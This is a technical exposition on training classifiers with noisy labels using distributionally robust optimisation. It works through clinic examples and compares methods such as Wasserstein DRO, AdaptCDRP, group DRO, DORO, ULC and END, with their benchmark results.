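Suppose a clinic knows that its clerks flip labels at random, but not how often. It doesn't need a special method to choose a classifier. If the flip rate η is below one half, solving the earlier formula for the true error gives

R = (R_noisy − η) / (1 − 2η).

This error rises with R_noisy for every η, so its worst case over a range of flip rates does too. Minimising the worst-case error therefore gives the same classifier as ignoring the noise.

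Not knowing the flip rate η changes only the guarantee on the classifier's error. A classifier that disagrees with 26% of the recorded labels has a true error of 10% if η = 0.2 and 20% if η = 0.1. If the clinic knows only that η lies between these values, it can guarantee only that the error is at most 20%. The worst case is at the lowest flip rate because, with fewer wrong labels, more of the disagreements must be the classifier's mistakes.

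This argument depends on symmetric noise and 0-1 loss. *Conformal Margin Risk Minimization* (2026) observes that most methods for noisy labels assume a noise model that rarely matches real corruption.

### Unequal noise rates

When clerks mislabel ill and healthy patients at different rates, considering the worst case over those rates can change which classifier we choose. Suppose a blood test has three possible results.

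| Result | Share of patients | Recorded as ill |
|---|---|---|
| Negative | 70% | 5% |
| Borderline | 20% | 48% |
| Positive | 10% | 80% |

As before, m is the share of ill patients recorded as healthy, and f is the share of healthy patients recorded as ill. If both rates are the same for every test result and sum to less than 100%, the records set an upper limit on each. The rate f cannot exceed 5%, or clerks would have recorded more than 5% of test-negative patients as ill. The rate m cannot exceed 20%, or they would have recorded fewer than 80% of test-positive patients as ill.

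The clinic can flag only positive patients, or borderline ones as well. With one noise rate fixed, each rule's true error only rises or only falls as the other rate increases, so its worst case is always at a corner of the range.

| Noise rates | Error if only positives are flagged | Error if borderline patients are flagged too |
|---|---|---|
| m = 0%, f = 0% | 15.1% | 15.9% |
| m = 20%, f = 0% | 16.4% | 12.4% |
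| m = 0%, f = 5% | 11.2% | 13.1% |
| m = 20%, f = 5% | 11.5% | 8.5% |

A classifier trained on the records in the ordinary way would flag only positive patients, because fewer than half of the borderline patients have a record of illness. Flagging the borderline patients too minimises the worst-case error, lowering it from 16.4% to 15.9%. It reduces worst-case regret by more, from 4.0 points to 1.9. A clinic that assumed mutual irreducibility would use only the last row and also flag the borderline patients.

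If the noise varies with the input, the worst-case rule can lead to the wrong choice. In the earlier example, clerks mislabelled 40% of blurred images and no sharp ones, which made a classifier with a true error of 10% look two points better than one with a true error of 8%. Suppose the clinic knows only that the flip rate on blurred images is between 0 and 40%. Both classifiers have their highest possible error at a flip rate of zero, where the recorded errors are the true ones, so the worst-case rule favours the one with the lower recorded error, which is actually worse. Worst-case regret gives a tie, because either classifier could be two points worse than the other.

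Searching through all the true distributions that fit the records can therefore lead back to trusting the records. Other methods start from the recorded labels, or from an estimate of the true ones, and consider the effect of changing some of those labels in the way that raises the loss most.

### A price for each flipped label

*Distributionally Robust Logistic Regression* (Shafieezadeh-Abadeh, Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn, 2015) uses a Wasserstein ball of radius r around the training records. As before, flipping a record's label counts as moving the record a distance of κ, so at most a fraction r/κ of the labels can flip. To allow for 5% wrong labels with r = 0.1, a clinic would need a κ of at most 2.

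Let z be the model's score for a record times its recorded label, which is +1 or −1. A large z means that the model confidently agrees with the record. The logistic loss is log(1 + exp(−z)), and flipping the label changes it to log(1 + exp(z)), an increase of exactly z. Shafieezadeh-Abadeh and colleagues prove that the worst-case loss is the minimum over λ ≥ ‖β‖ of

λr + average loss + average of max(0, z − λκ).

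Here ‖β‖ is the most that the score can change when an input moves by one unit. Flipping a label raises the loss by z but incurs a penalty of λκ, so it gives a net increase only if z exceeds λκ. The expression is convex for a linear model, so standard software can minimise it.

As an example of the last term, suppose inputs cannot move and 5 of 100 labels may flip. The worst distribution flips the five labels that the model predicts correctly with the most confidence. If their average z is 4, the average loss rises by 0.2. Under 0-1 loss, five flips would add five percentage points to the error of any classifier with at least five correct answers, so the ranking of these classifiers would stay the same.

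With the logistic loss, the extra term penalises confidence. If clerks recorded 90% of patients with a certain X-ray as ill, an ordinarily trained model would predict a 90% chance of illness for these patients. If 5% of their labels may change, the best prediction is 85%, so they are still classified as ill. The method does not identify or repair wrong labels, and a wrongly labelled record keeps its full loss when the model confidently predicts the other label. Distributionally robust training can even give such records more weight, so *Learning to Forget with Information Divergence Reweighted Objectives for Noisy Labels* (2025) minimises the loss over the nearby distributions instead of maximising it.

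As κ goes to infinity, flips become impossible and the last term vanishes, leaving the average loss plus r‖β‖, which is ordinary regularised logistic regression. Shafieezadeh-Abadeh and colleagues point out that using an infinite κ means believing that the input determines the label and that every label is correct, which they consider untenable in most applications. *Regularization via Mass Transportation* (Shafieezadeh-Abadeh, Kuhn and Mohajerin Esfahani, 2017) extends the result to many other losses and shows how to compute the worst distribution for a given model. A clinic could use that distribution to find which labels would do the most damage if they were wrong.

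The user of this method must choose κ. *A First-Order Algorithmic Framework for Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Logistic Regression* (2019) interprets κ as the reliability of the labels and calls a finite κ the more relevant case in practice. Frogner and colleagues set κ to 1 in all their experiments. A label audit would be a better basis, because it suggests what fraction of flipped labels r/κ should cover. But a single κ penalizes both kinds of mistake equally, so it cannot represent clerks who miss 20% of ill patients and mislabel only 5% of healthy ones. The radius r also controls how far inputs can move, so raising it to allow more label flips also allows larger changes in the inputs.

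### Doubt about the true label

A ball centred on the recorded labels makes no use of what a clinic knows about its clerks' error rates. Suppose an X-ray suggests a 30% chance of illness and a clerk has recorded the patient as ill. If clerks record m = 20% of ill patients as healthy and f = 5% of healthy patients as ill, Bayes' rule raises the chance to 87%. If f is really 15%, the chance is 70%. The clinic can use its best estimate of the noise rates and still allow for errors in the result.

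Guo, Yi and Wang (2024), in *Learning from Noisy Labels via Conditional Distributionally Robust Optimization*, do this for data labelled by several annotators. Let ỹ be the noisy labels for input x, and let P̂(y | x, ỹ) be the estimated probabilities of its true class. They choose the classifier h that minimises

E[ max over Q of E_Q[loss(h(x), y)] ],

where the outer average is over inputs and their noisy labels, and Q can be any distribution of the true class within Wasserstein distance ε of P̂. If changing a label costs κ and the distance is of order p, a total probability of up to ρ = (ε/κ)^p can move between classes. With ρ = 0.1, the patient's 87% could be anything from 77% to 97%.

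For a single case, the dual of the inner maximum is

min over γ ≥ 0 of γε^p + E_P̂[ max over y′ of (loss(h(x), y′) − γκ^p·1[y′ ≠ y]) ],

where the indicator 1[y′ ≠ y] is 1 if the label changes and 0 otherwise. As with λ above, a label changes only if the rise in loss exceeds its price, here γκ^p. Guo and colleagues use one γ for the whole data set, which avoids solving a separate problem for each case and gives an upper bound on the original objective. When p = 1, this is equivalent to limiting the average change across cases. The probabilities for one case can then move by more than ρ if others move by less.

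For a single case with two classes, their solution to the robust objective with cross-entropy subtracts ρ from the probability of the likelier class, but never takes it below 50%. If ρ = 0.1, an estimate of 87% becomes 77%, and 55% becomes 50%. A model flexible enough to treat every case separately would therefore make the same decisions as it would without the robust objective, apart from ties. A less flexible model could make different decisions, because reducing confidence changes how much each case influences the fit.

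With more than two classes, the best prediction can rule out some classes without settling on a single class. Suppose the estimates are 50%, 40% and 10%, ρ is 0.15, and the loss is one minus the probability given to the true class. The best prediction then gives 50% to each of the two most likely classes and nothing to the third.

The solution also leads to a rule for assigning *pseudo-labels*, which are estimated labels that training treats as true. The rule divides the highest class probability by the second highest and assigns the more likely label only if this ratio reaches a threshold C. For two classes, ρ = 0.1 and the same loss, C is 0.6/0.4 = 1.5. The patient with an 87% chance of illness has a ratio of about 7 and gets the label "ill". A patient at 55% has a ratio of 1.2, so training leaves that patient out for now. The ratio may be low because the annotators are unreliable or because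 the X-ray is ambiguous. If the X-ray is ambiguous, training omits a kind of patient that the classifier will be used on.

Guo and colleagues combine these elements in an algorithm called AdaptCDRP:

1. Train on each image's majority label for 20 to 30 passes through the data.
2. Select the images with the lowest losses, treat their majority labels as true, and count the annotators' mistakes to estimate the noise rates.
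3. Combine these rates with the predictions of two networks to estimate the true-class probabilities, and assign pseudo-labels to the clear cases.
4. Train each network with the robust loss on the pseudo-labels derived from the other.
5. Adjust γ and return to step 3.

The second step needs a rough estimate of the overall noise rate to decide how many images to keep. It also treats a shared mistake as correct if the network has learned to reproduce it.

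### How well did conditional DRO work?

Guo and colleagues simulated five annotators whose mistakes depended on the picture, and gave the algorithm only one randomly chosen label per image. The table shows the average test accuracy over five runs at three average error rates. "Best alternative" is the highest accuracy in each column among the 12 other methods designed for noisy labels.

| Training | CIFAR-10, 20% wrong | CIFAR-10, 35% wrong | CIFAR-10, 50% wrong | CIFAR-100, 20% wrong | CIFAR-100, 35% wrong | CIFAR-100, 50% wrong |
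|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, noisy labels | 80.9% | 76.1% | 69.7% | 51.0% | 44.8% | 38.5% |
| Best alternative | 85.4% | 82.0% | 81.3% | 58.7% | 53.1% | 49.0% |
| AdaptCDRP | 88.1% | 87.4% | 86.6% | 60.2% | 56.7% | 54.2% |

AdaptCDRP's accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell by only 1.5 points as the label error rate rose from 20% to 50%, while that of ordinary training fell by more than 11. On CIFAR-100, AdaptCDRP reached 60.2% with a fifth of the labels wrong, while ordinary training reached only 58.8% with correct labels. Noisy labels are unlikely to be better than correct ones, so part of AdaptCDRP's advantage probably comes from other features of the algorithm, such as training two networks together. The worst-case term does seem to contribute, because accuracy was relatively low when ε was close to zero, though it also fell when ε was too large.

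On four data sets labeled by people, AdaptCDRP beat the best alternative by 0.1 to 1.1 points, compared with 1.5 to 5.4 points on the simulated noise. On LabelMe, a set of annotated photographs, it scored 83.4% and the best alternative scored 83.3%, a difference well within the standard errors. It still beat ordinary training on the majority labels by 3 to 7 points on all four sets.

### A set built from annotators

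Venkatesh, Hüllermeier and colleagues (2026), in *Structured Credal Learning*, build the ambiguity set from actual annotators, so they don't have to choose a radius. They start with a list of *environments*, which are possible distributions of inputs, such as the patients at different hospitals. They describe each annotator by the probability of each label for each input. Each pairing of an environment with an annotator defines a joint distribution of inputs and labels, and the ambiguity set is the convex hull of these distributions.

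As with the hospital group described earlier, a classifier's worst-case risk over the hull is its highest risk under any single hospital-annotator pair, so with three hospitals and four annotators, training only has to consider 12 distributions. The method needs no radius, but someone still has to choose which hospitals and annotators to include.

The *diameter* of the set is the largest total variation distance between any two of its members. If a classifier is trained under one member and used under another, then with high probability its risk under the second exceeds the lowest risk achievable under the first by at most the diameter plus a sampling error. More data reduce the sampling error but not the diameter.

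Let C be the distance between two environments, and let A₁ and A₂ be the average distances between two annotators' label probabilities in the first and second environments. If only the annotator changes, the distance between the joint distributions is A₁ or A₂, depending on the environment. If only the environment changes, the distance is C. If both change, it is at least the larger of |A₁ − C| and |A₂ − C|, and at most C plus the smaller of A₁ and A₂.

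For the whole set, let C_max be the largest distance between environments, A_max the largest average disagreement in any environment, and a_max the largest disagreement on any single input. Then

max(C_max, A_max) ≤ diameter ≤ C_max + min(A_max, (1 − C_max)·a_max).

The factor 1 − C_max is there because a disagreement between annotators can add to the distance only where the environments overlap.

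Suppose two radiologists give the same label probabilities for sharp images but differ by 40 percentage points on blurred ones. If 10% of images are blurred at one hospital and 60% at another, their average disagreement is 4% at the first and 24% at the second. The environments are 50% apart, so the diameter is between 50% and 70%. A team that measured disagreement only at the first hospital would greatly underestimate it at the second, even with the same radiologists. Venkatesh and colleagues call this interaction the *gating effect*, because the environment determines how much of the annotators' disagreement is visible.

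### When only the labels are in doubt

With a single environment, the diameter is the largest average disagreement between any two annotators. If each annotator always gives the same label to the same input, this is the share of cases on which those two annotators disagree. A team can measure the diameter without knowing any true labels. Venkatesh and colleagues calculate that, with ten annotators, about 375 cases are enough to estimate it to within 10 percentage points with 95% confidence.

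If annotators sometimes change their minds, the observed disagreement is only an upper bound on the diameter. Suppose two annotators each flip the true label at random in 10% of cases. They disagree on 18% of cases, so a formula in the paper gives a diameter of 18%. But their label probabilities are identical, so the distance between them is zero by the paper's definition. The set contains a single distribution, in which 10% of labels are wrong, and robust training is the same as ordinary training on noisy labels.

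Disagreement also limits what any method can guarantee. If two consistent annotators disagree on 20% of cases, any classifier must contradict at least one of them on each of those cases. Its error rates against the two annotators therefore sum to at least 20%, so the larger is at least 10%. Venkatesh and colleagues use this argument to prove that no learning algorithm can always keep the worst-case excess risk below half the diameter.

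They suggest that minimising the highest error against any annotator could help in medical imaging, where a few experts may notice a rare but critical finding that a majority vote would discard. But this rule also gives weight to careless annotators. Suppose 30% of patients are ill, two annotators label everyone correctly, and a third calls everyone healthy. A majority vote makes no mistakes, whereas this rule flags only half of the ill patients, so that it disagrees with each annotator on 15% of cases, and its true error is 15%. Nobody can tell from the labels alone whether the dissenting annotator is the expert or the careless one.

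Venkatesh and colleagues did not train any classifiers, so their experiments do not test this trade-off. They simulated 20 environments and ten annotators, and the distances between all 40,000 pairs of distributions satisfied the bounds. When both the environment and the annotator changed, the upper bound exceeded the distance by 0.10 on average for annotators with fixed labels and by 0.17 for those with probabilistic ones. In another simulation, estimates of the diameter from 1,000 cases were off by about 0.012 on average. These results support the mathematics but are not evidence that training on such a set improves accuracy.

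### Is the true labelling in the set?

The guarantee covers the true labels only if the true labelling rule is a mixture of the annotators' rules, which is a strong assumption. For every input, the true probability of illness must lie between the lowest and highest probabilities that the annotators give. If each input has one definite true label, at least one annotator must label every input correctly, because a mixture gives a label with certainty only if every annotator in it does.

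This assumption can fail without causing harm. Suppose three annotators each mislabel a different 10% of cases. None of them is always right, so the true rule lies outside the set. But at least two of them label each case correctly, so a classifier that follows the majority makes no mistakes on the true labels. This classifier also has the lowest worst-case disagreement, because it disagrees with each annotator on only 10% of cases.

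The diameter, like kappa, does not detect mistakes that the annotators share. If all three mislabel the same 10% of examples, the diameter is zero, and a classifier that copies them has a worst-case error of 0% over the set but a true error of 10%. To estimate disagreement, Venkatesh and colleagues assume that annotators work independently given the input, but annotators can still share mistakes that the input itself causes.

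Adding annotators helps only if they make different mistakes. In the occupation-coding example, a set built from one institute's experts would suggest much less uncertainty than one that included experts from several institutes.

Checked labels can show that the assumption fails. If annotators are consistent, every mixture of their rules reproduces the labels on which they all agree, so one reliable biopsy that contradicts a unanimous label is enough to reject the assumption. Checked labels can also provide a weaker guarantee without the assumption. A classifier's true error is at most its rate of disagreement with an annotator plus that annotator's own error rate. If a classifier disagrees with a radiologist on 10% of cases and biopsies show that the radiologist is wrong on 8%, the classifier's true error is at most 18%, apart from sampling error. The biopsies must include unanimous cases,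 because checking only disputed cases would miss every mistake that all the annotators share.

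## What goes wrong when worst-case training meets mislabelled examples?

Clinics are often unsure of both their class proportions and their labels, and protecting against one problem can make the other worse. If the ambiguity set lets each training example's weight change separately, the worst distribution puts more weight on the examples with the highest losses. Mislabelled examples usually have high losses because a good classifier confidently predicts their true class.

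### Five wrong labels in a hundred

Suppose a classifier has a loss of 0.1 on each of 95 correctly labelled examples and a loss of 4 on each of five mislabelled ones. The table compares it with a useless classifier that predicts a 50% chance of illness for every patient, so its loss is 0.693 on every example.

| Objective | Trained classifier | Useless classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Average loss | 0.295 | 0.693 |
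| Worst case over a KL ball of radius 0.511 | 1.59 | 0.693 |
| CVaR at 5% | 4 | 0.693 |
| Higher of the two class losses | 0.334 | 0.693 |

CVaR at α = 5% is the mean of the five highest losses, all of which come from mislabelled examples. The worst-case distribution in the KL ball gives mislabelled examples 38% of the weight. Both objectives are lower for the useless classifier than for the trained one, and for CVaR this would reverse only if α were above about a third.

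In the last row, only the proportions of the two classes can change. Each class has 50 examples, with three mislabelled in one and two in the other. The worse class has a loss of (47 × 0.1 + 3 × 4)/50 = 0.334, not much above the average. Giving this class more weight raises the weight of its 47 correct labels along with its three wrong ones.

CVaR can also lower accuracy when no label noise has been added. Tyo and Lipton (2023), in *Meta-Learning Mini-Batch Risk Functionals*, trained a network on CIFAR-10 this way. When they used only the worst tenth of each batch of 100 pictures, accuracy fell from 91.1% to 68.2%. Ordinary training for the first half of the run raised it to 79.1%. They point out that the CVaR of a small batch is a biased estimate of the CVaR of the whole data set.

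### When does reweighting examples change nothing?

Reweighting individual examples may not help even when every label is correct. In the earlier comparison of ambiguity sets, every set that allowed such reweighting favoured the classifier with the lower ordinary error. Hu, Niu and colleagues (2016) prove in *Does Distributionally Robust Supervised Learning Give Robust Classifiers?* that this holds under 0-1 loss for every φ-divergence ball, unless the worst-case error has reached 100%. The worst distribution can give all mistakes one weight and all correct predictions another, so the worst-case error depends only on the share of mistakes.

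With a graded loss, the result needs stronger conditions. The model must be able to represent any function, the true training distribution must be known, and the loss must be one, like cross-entropy, whose minimiser picks the most probable class. Some minimiser of the worst-case risk then makes the same decisions as the Bayes classifier for the training distribution, although its probabilities may differ.

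For two-class problems with a limited model and a finite sample, Hu and colleagues prove the weaker result that any solution where robust training can settle is also one where ordinary training with a steeper loss can settle. A steeper loss makes the model respond more strongly to examples it gets badly wrong. In the KL ball, for example, the worst distribution multiplies each example's weight by exp(L/λ), up to rescaling. The logistic loss is L = log(1 + exp(−z)), where z is the score times the label, so at λ = 1 the multiplier is 1 + exp(−z). The slope of L is −exp(−z)/(1 + exp(−z)), and multiplying the two gives −exp(−z), which is the slope of the exponential loss, exp(−z).

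The slope grows from 0.98 to 54.6 in size at z = −4, where the model confidently contradicts the label, but only from 0.12 to 0.14 at z = 2, where the model agrees with it. A limited model may therefore make different decisions than it would after ordinary training, but the difference will come from the records it disagrees with most, many of which may be mislabelled. Hu and colleagues conclude that the steeper loss does more harm than good in classification.

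Their remedy is to have the user sort the training examples into categories, such as classes, subtypes of a disease or places of collection, and to assume that only the categories' shares can change. With classes as the categories, this is the restricted ball described earlier. If the ball limits the average squared change in weight to a small enough δ, the worst-case risk has a simple form:

worst-case risk = ordinary risk + √δ × standard deviation of the category risks.

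Classifier A, which errs on 5% of healthy patients and 30% of ill ones, has an ordinary error of 7.5% and a standard deviation of 7.5 points when 10% of patients are ill. The smallest ball that allows half the patients to be ill has δ = 1.78, so A's worst-case error is 7.5 + √1.78 × 7.5 = 17.5%, as before. B's error is the same on both classes, so its standard deviation is zero and its worst-case error stays at 15%.

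Hu and colleagues compared the methods with linear models on eight data sets, using a KL radius of 0.5. Each cell below gives the ordinary test error, then the worst error over class proportions within that radius.

| Data | Ordinary training | Reweighting examples | Reweighting classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult (census records) | 15.3% / 30.4% | 15.4% / 30.4% | 18.7% / 19.1% |
| Letter (printed letters) | 14.3% / 36.6% | 15.2% / 34.7% | 19.3% / 22.5% |
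| Satimage (satellite images) | 25.2% / 39.5% | 30.8% / 47.9% | 32.2% / 39.6% |
| MNIST | 10.0% / 14.4% | 11.5% / 15.9% | 12.7% / 13.8% |

Reweighting examples raised the ordinary error on all eight data sets. Reweighting classes lowered the worst-case error on every data set except Satimage, where it also raised the ordinary error by seven points. The test favours class reweighting because it used the same set of class proportions as the training.

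### Training for the worst group

Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, applied the same idea to large networks, with groups that combine the label with a misleading cue. In their Waterbirds data, most waterbirds appear against water and most landbirds against land. A network can do well by relying on the background, but it then fails on waterbirds over land, which make up only 56 of the 4,795 training pictures. *Group DRO* minimises the loss on the group where that loss is highest, and requires a group label for each training example.

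They also used CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs in which few men are blond, and MultiNLI, in which a network has to judge whether one sentence follows from another. In MultiNLI, words such as "never" are a misleading sign of contradiction. The table shows accuracy on the worst group.

| Training | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, to convergence | 60.0% | 41.1% | 65.7% |
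| Group DRO, to convergence | 76.9% | 41.1% | 66.4% |
| Ordinary, stopped early | 6.7% | 25.0% | 66.0% |
| Group DRO, stopped early | 86.0% | 88.3% | 77.7% |

A network that fits every training example has almost no loss on any group, so group DRO has little left to improve, just as class weights lose their effect. Sagawa and colleagues write that group DRO and ordinary training performed similarly at convergence, but on Waterbirds the gap was 17 points. If training stops early, some loss remains, and group DRO keeps most of it from falling on the rare group. Average accuracy was then 0.6 to 2.8 points lower than with ordinary training stopped early. A much stronger penalty on large network weights worked about as well as early stopping on the two image sets, but not on MultiNLI.

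Small groups also lose more accuracy between training and testing. In the Waterbirds network with the strong penalty, the drop was 15.4 points for the smallest group and 1.0 for the largest. Sagawa and colleagues therefore propose adding C/√n to the loss of a group with n examples before picking the worst group, where C is a constant the user tunes. A group of 56 gets ten times the addition that a group of 5,600 gets.

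Groups dilute wrong labels only if they are large enough, and when groups are defined by the recorded label, mislabelled examples from one group can end up in another. Suppose a data set has 60,000 dark-haired men and 1,400 blond men, and annotators record the wrong hair colour for 1% of each. The group recorded as blond men then contains 1,386 blond men and 600 dark-haired ones, so about 30% of its labels are wrong. Group DRO would probably give this group the most weight.

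### Discarding the highest losses

Often the groups are unknown, so training has to use individual examples instead. Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2021), in *DORO*, tested whether outliers explain why DRO then works badly. They used COMPAS, a dataset for predicting whether someone will reoffend within two years. On its 5,049 training records, DRO was less accurate than ordinary training, and its accuracy fluctuated. They then trained an ordinary network, removed the 200 records with the highest losses, and repeated this until they had removed 1,000. DRO worked well on the rest. When they flipped 20% of the remaining labels, ordinary training got only slightly worse, while DRO became much less accurate and less stable.

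The flipping experiment is good evidence that wrong labels harm DRO, but the removal experiment is harder to interpret. Even the paper's best COMPAS classifiers were right only about 69% of the time, so the removed fifth probably included many correct records of people whose behaviour was hard to predict. DRO may have improved because the remaining data contained less aleatoric uncertainty rather than fewer mistakes.

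Their method, DORO (distributional and outlier robust optimisation), treats the training data as a Huber mixture of clean data and a fraction ε of junk. Among all the ways to remove such a fraction, it uses the one that leaves the lowest worst-case risk. In each batch, the algorithm:

1. sorts the examples by loss;
2. drops the fraction ε with the highest losses;
3. computes the worst-case loss of the rest and updates the network.

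In the example with 100 records, dropping 5% removes every wrong label, and the CVaR at 5% falls from 4 to 0.1. Dropping only 3% leaves two wrong labels, and the CVaR is still 1.71, almost all of it from those two.

The table shows accuracy on the worst group for COMPAS, CelebA and CivilComments, a set of online comments that a network has to classify as toxic or not. The χ² ball limits the average squared change in weight.

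| Training | COMPAS | CelebA | CivilComments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 68.8% | 53.9% | 64.6% |
| CVaR | 68.2% | 66.4% | 63.9% |
| CVaR with DORO | 69.1% | 72.2% | 68.0% |
| χ² ball | 67.3% | 67.8% | 65.6% |
| χ² ball with DORO | 69.2% | 68.3% | 67.2% |

DORO raised the worst-group accuracy of DRO in every case. For the χ² ball on CelebA, though, the gain was only half a point, with 95% intervals of about ±3 points without DORO and ±2 with it. DRO also lowered average accuracy on CelebA, from 95.0% with ordinary training to 82.8% with CVaR. These results also depend on group labels, which Zhai and colleagues used to choose the best network on validation data. None of the ways they tried to choose without them was satisfactory.

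The CelebA results also show that the method has little room for error in how much data it drops. With α fixed at 20%, worst-group accuracy was highest at ε = 0.5% and fell at larger values. The smallest group makes up about 0.8% of the data, so a filter that drops 0.5% could remove more than half of that group. The theory sets α to the size of the smallest group, but values around 25% worked best.

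Zhai and colleagues prove that the risk of the worst group on clean data is at most the larger of two quantities. One is three times the CVaR that DORO computes from the contaminated data, and the other is

(3σ/α) × √(ε/(1 − ε)),

where σ² is an upper limit on the mean squared loss. With 0-1 loss, σ = 1 and α = 10%, the second quantity is below 100% only if fewer than about one record in 900 is junk. They also prove that the best achievable gap in CVaR can shrink as slowly as √ε if nothing more is known than a limit on the mean squared loss.

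*Distributionally Robust Optimization with Adversarial Data Contamination* (2025) objects that DORO's algorithm has no guarantee of convergence and that its filter can fail even at estimating a mean. When there are many measurements per patient, outliers need not have the largest losses. Suppose each patient has 100 independent measurements with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. A typical patient is then about 10 units from the true mean. If 5% of the records are junk and all lie 10 units from the true mean in the same direction, they shift the average half a unit towards them. The junk records are then about 9.5 units from the average, closer than most genuine patients, so the filter discards genuine patients instead.

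The same paper argues that DORO's guarantees are weaker than those in robust statistics. When the data have bounded fourth moments, known methods can estimate a model's parameters with an error of order ε^(3/4). DORO's guarantee allows a gap of order √ε in the loss, which under squared loss corresponds to a parameter error of order ε^(1/4). If 1% of the data is junk, the second error is ten times the first, ignoring constants. The 2025 paper still describes objectives that combine both kinds of robustness as hard to optimise efficiently with provable guarantees.

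Averaging over possible distributions does not avoid the problem either. *Data-Driven DRO and Economic Decision Theory* (2024) replaces the worst case with a smooth form of ambiguity aversion, but notes that this still tends to give outliers too much weight, so it adds a filter like DORO's.

### Outliers and the Wasserstein ball

Outliers cause another problem for balls defined by Wasserstein distance, which measures how far probability has to move. If 1% of patient records contain a measurement error of 1,000 units, the recorded distribution is about 10 units from the clean one. A ball large enough to include the clean distribution also includes distributions in which every patient's measurement is off by 10 units.

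*Distributionally Robust Learning* (2021) argues that an ordinary Wasserstein ball can still work if outliers are rare and the radius is well chosen. If a share q of the data comes from an outlier distribution at distance D from the clean one, the mixture is qD from the clean distribution and (1 − q)D from the outlier distribution. In the example, where q is 1% and D is 1,000, a ball around the mixture with any radius between 10 and 990 includes the clean distribution and excludes the outlier distribution. The worst-case risk is then a valid upper bound on the clean risk, but with a radius of at least 10 the bound may be too loose to help in choosing a classifier.

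*Outlier-Robust Wasserstein DRO* (Nietert, Goldfeld and Shafiee, 2023) treats the two kinds of error separately, using a set that allows for small movements of all the data and arbitrary corruption of a fraction ε. With ε = 1%, the radius no longer has to be 10 to account for the faulty measurements. The paper proves bounds on the excess risk that no method can improve on in the worst case, and turns training into a convex problem that computers can solve efficiently.

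### Why rare cases look like wrong labels

All these filters have to identify bad data, but a high loss shows only that the model's prediction doesn't match the recorded label. Suppose 2% of a clinic's records are mislabelled and another 1% belong to patients with an unusual form of the disease, whom the classifier labels healthy. If all these records have similarly high losses, a filter that drops the 3% with the highest losses will remove them all. A third of the dropped records will be correct, and they will include every example from which the classifier could have learned the unusual form.

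The confusion is worse when class sizes are unequal. In *Uncertainty-Aware Learning Against Label Noise on Imbalanced Datasets*, Huang, Bai and colleagues reduced half the classes in CIFAR-10 to a tenth of their size and replaced half of all labels with random wrong ones. A network has higher losses on rare classes, so the losses of correctly labelled rare examples overlap with those of mislabelled common ones. A standard filter that compares losses across all classes treated most examples with rare-class labels as noise.

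The problem is harder because that filter was largely right. Each rare class keeps 250 correctly labelled pictures but receives about 1,500 mislabelled ones, mostly from the common classes. Only one in seven pictures labelled as that class is correct, so a filter that discards them all is usually right about each picture but removes the class completely.

Huang and colleagues' method, ULC, compares each example's loss only with the losses of examples that have the same recorded label. It also treats a label as less reliable if the network is uncertain, and adds random noise to the network's outputs during training so that the remaining wrong labels affect the network less. The table shows accuracy on test sets with equally sized classes, after training with half the labels wrong and half the classes reduced to a tenth of their size.

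| Training | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary cross-entropy | 68.4% | 43.0% |
| DivideMix, which compares losses across classes | 66.9% | 44.2% |
| ULC | 92.5% | 57.2% |
| ULC without separate classes | 70.5% | 50.2% |
| ULC without the uncertainty term | 89.9% | 53.2% |
| ULC without output noise | 91.2% | 52.2% |

On CIFAR-10, most of the gain comes from comparing losses within each class. With the same noise but equal class sizes, DivideMix reached 94.6% and ULC 95.2%. On Clothing1M, which has real label noise and whose classes were nearly balanced in training, DivideMix scored 74.8% and ULC 74.9%. The benefit therefore seems to come from handling imbalance, although average accuracy does not show the accuracy on the worst class.

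Huang and colleagues call their uncertainty term epistemic, but they calculate it as the entropy of the average of ten predictions, which is the total uncertainty in the decomposition described earlier. Their method therefore also lowers the credibility of a label when the picture is ambiguous to everyone.

### Looking for uncertainty instead of high loss

Some methods look for rare cases to give them more weight, and label noise can harm these methods just as badly. *Just Train Twice* (JTT) trains a network, collects the examples it gets wrong, and trains a second network on data in which those examples appear many times. *Improving Group Robustness Under Noisy Labels Using Predictive Uncertainty* (Oh et al., 2022) tests JTT on Waterbirds with some of the labels flipped. The paper's own method, END, repeats the examples with the most uncertain predictions. SSA is another method for improving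 worst-group accuracy. The table shows accuracy on the worst group.

| Training | No flips | 10% | 20% | 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 68.7% | 64.8% | 64.9% | 62.9% |
| JTT | 84.6% | 56.5% | 6.0% | 2.7% |
| SSA | 88.7% | 87.2% | 80.3% | 74.7% |
| END | 82.8% | 84.2% | 83.2% | 81.8% |

With 30% of labels flipped, JTT's average accuracy was 10.7%, well below the 50% of a coin toss. If the first network is mostly right, the examples it appears to get wrong are mostly those with flipped labels. If each of these then appears 20 times in the new training data, wrong labels outnumber correct ones by more than eight to one, and the second network learns the classes the wrong way round.

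Predictive uncertainty can avoid this because it depends on the picture, not its recorded label. A landbird over land mislabelled "waterbird" has a high loss, but the network still predicts "landbird" with high confidence. A waterbird over land gives the network conflicting cues, so its prediction is uncertain regardless of the recorded label. Oh et al. prove, for a linear model with randomly flipped labels, that wrong labels are no more common among the most uncertain examples than in the data as a whole.

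A network that memorises its labels would lose this advantage. END therefore finds the uncertain examples with a Bayesian network trained on mean absolute error and a penalty on overconfidence. On Waterbirds with 30% of labels flipped, up to 30% of the examples it selected were from the rare groups, compared with 5% of all examples.

The other 70% were not, and END does not separate epistemic uncertainty from aleatoric, so it may select a blurred picture that no amount of training would make clear. The tests also flipped labels at random, whereas people make more mistakes on blurred pictures. With human mistakes, the uncertain examples would contain more wrong labels than the rest, and repeating them could do harm. Oh and colleagues suggest that leaving out the aleatoric part might improve the method.

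### Taking the most favourable label

Training can accept a wider set of labels for a suspicious record instead of removing it. *Mitigating Label Noise through Data Ambiguation* (Lienen and Hüllermeier, 2023) uses the lowest loss over a set of distributions, whereas DRO uses the highest. Each example has its own credal set of possible class probabilities. The recorded label counts as fully plausible, as does any other class to which the network gives a probability of at least β. The remaining classes together can have a probability of at most α.

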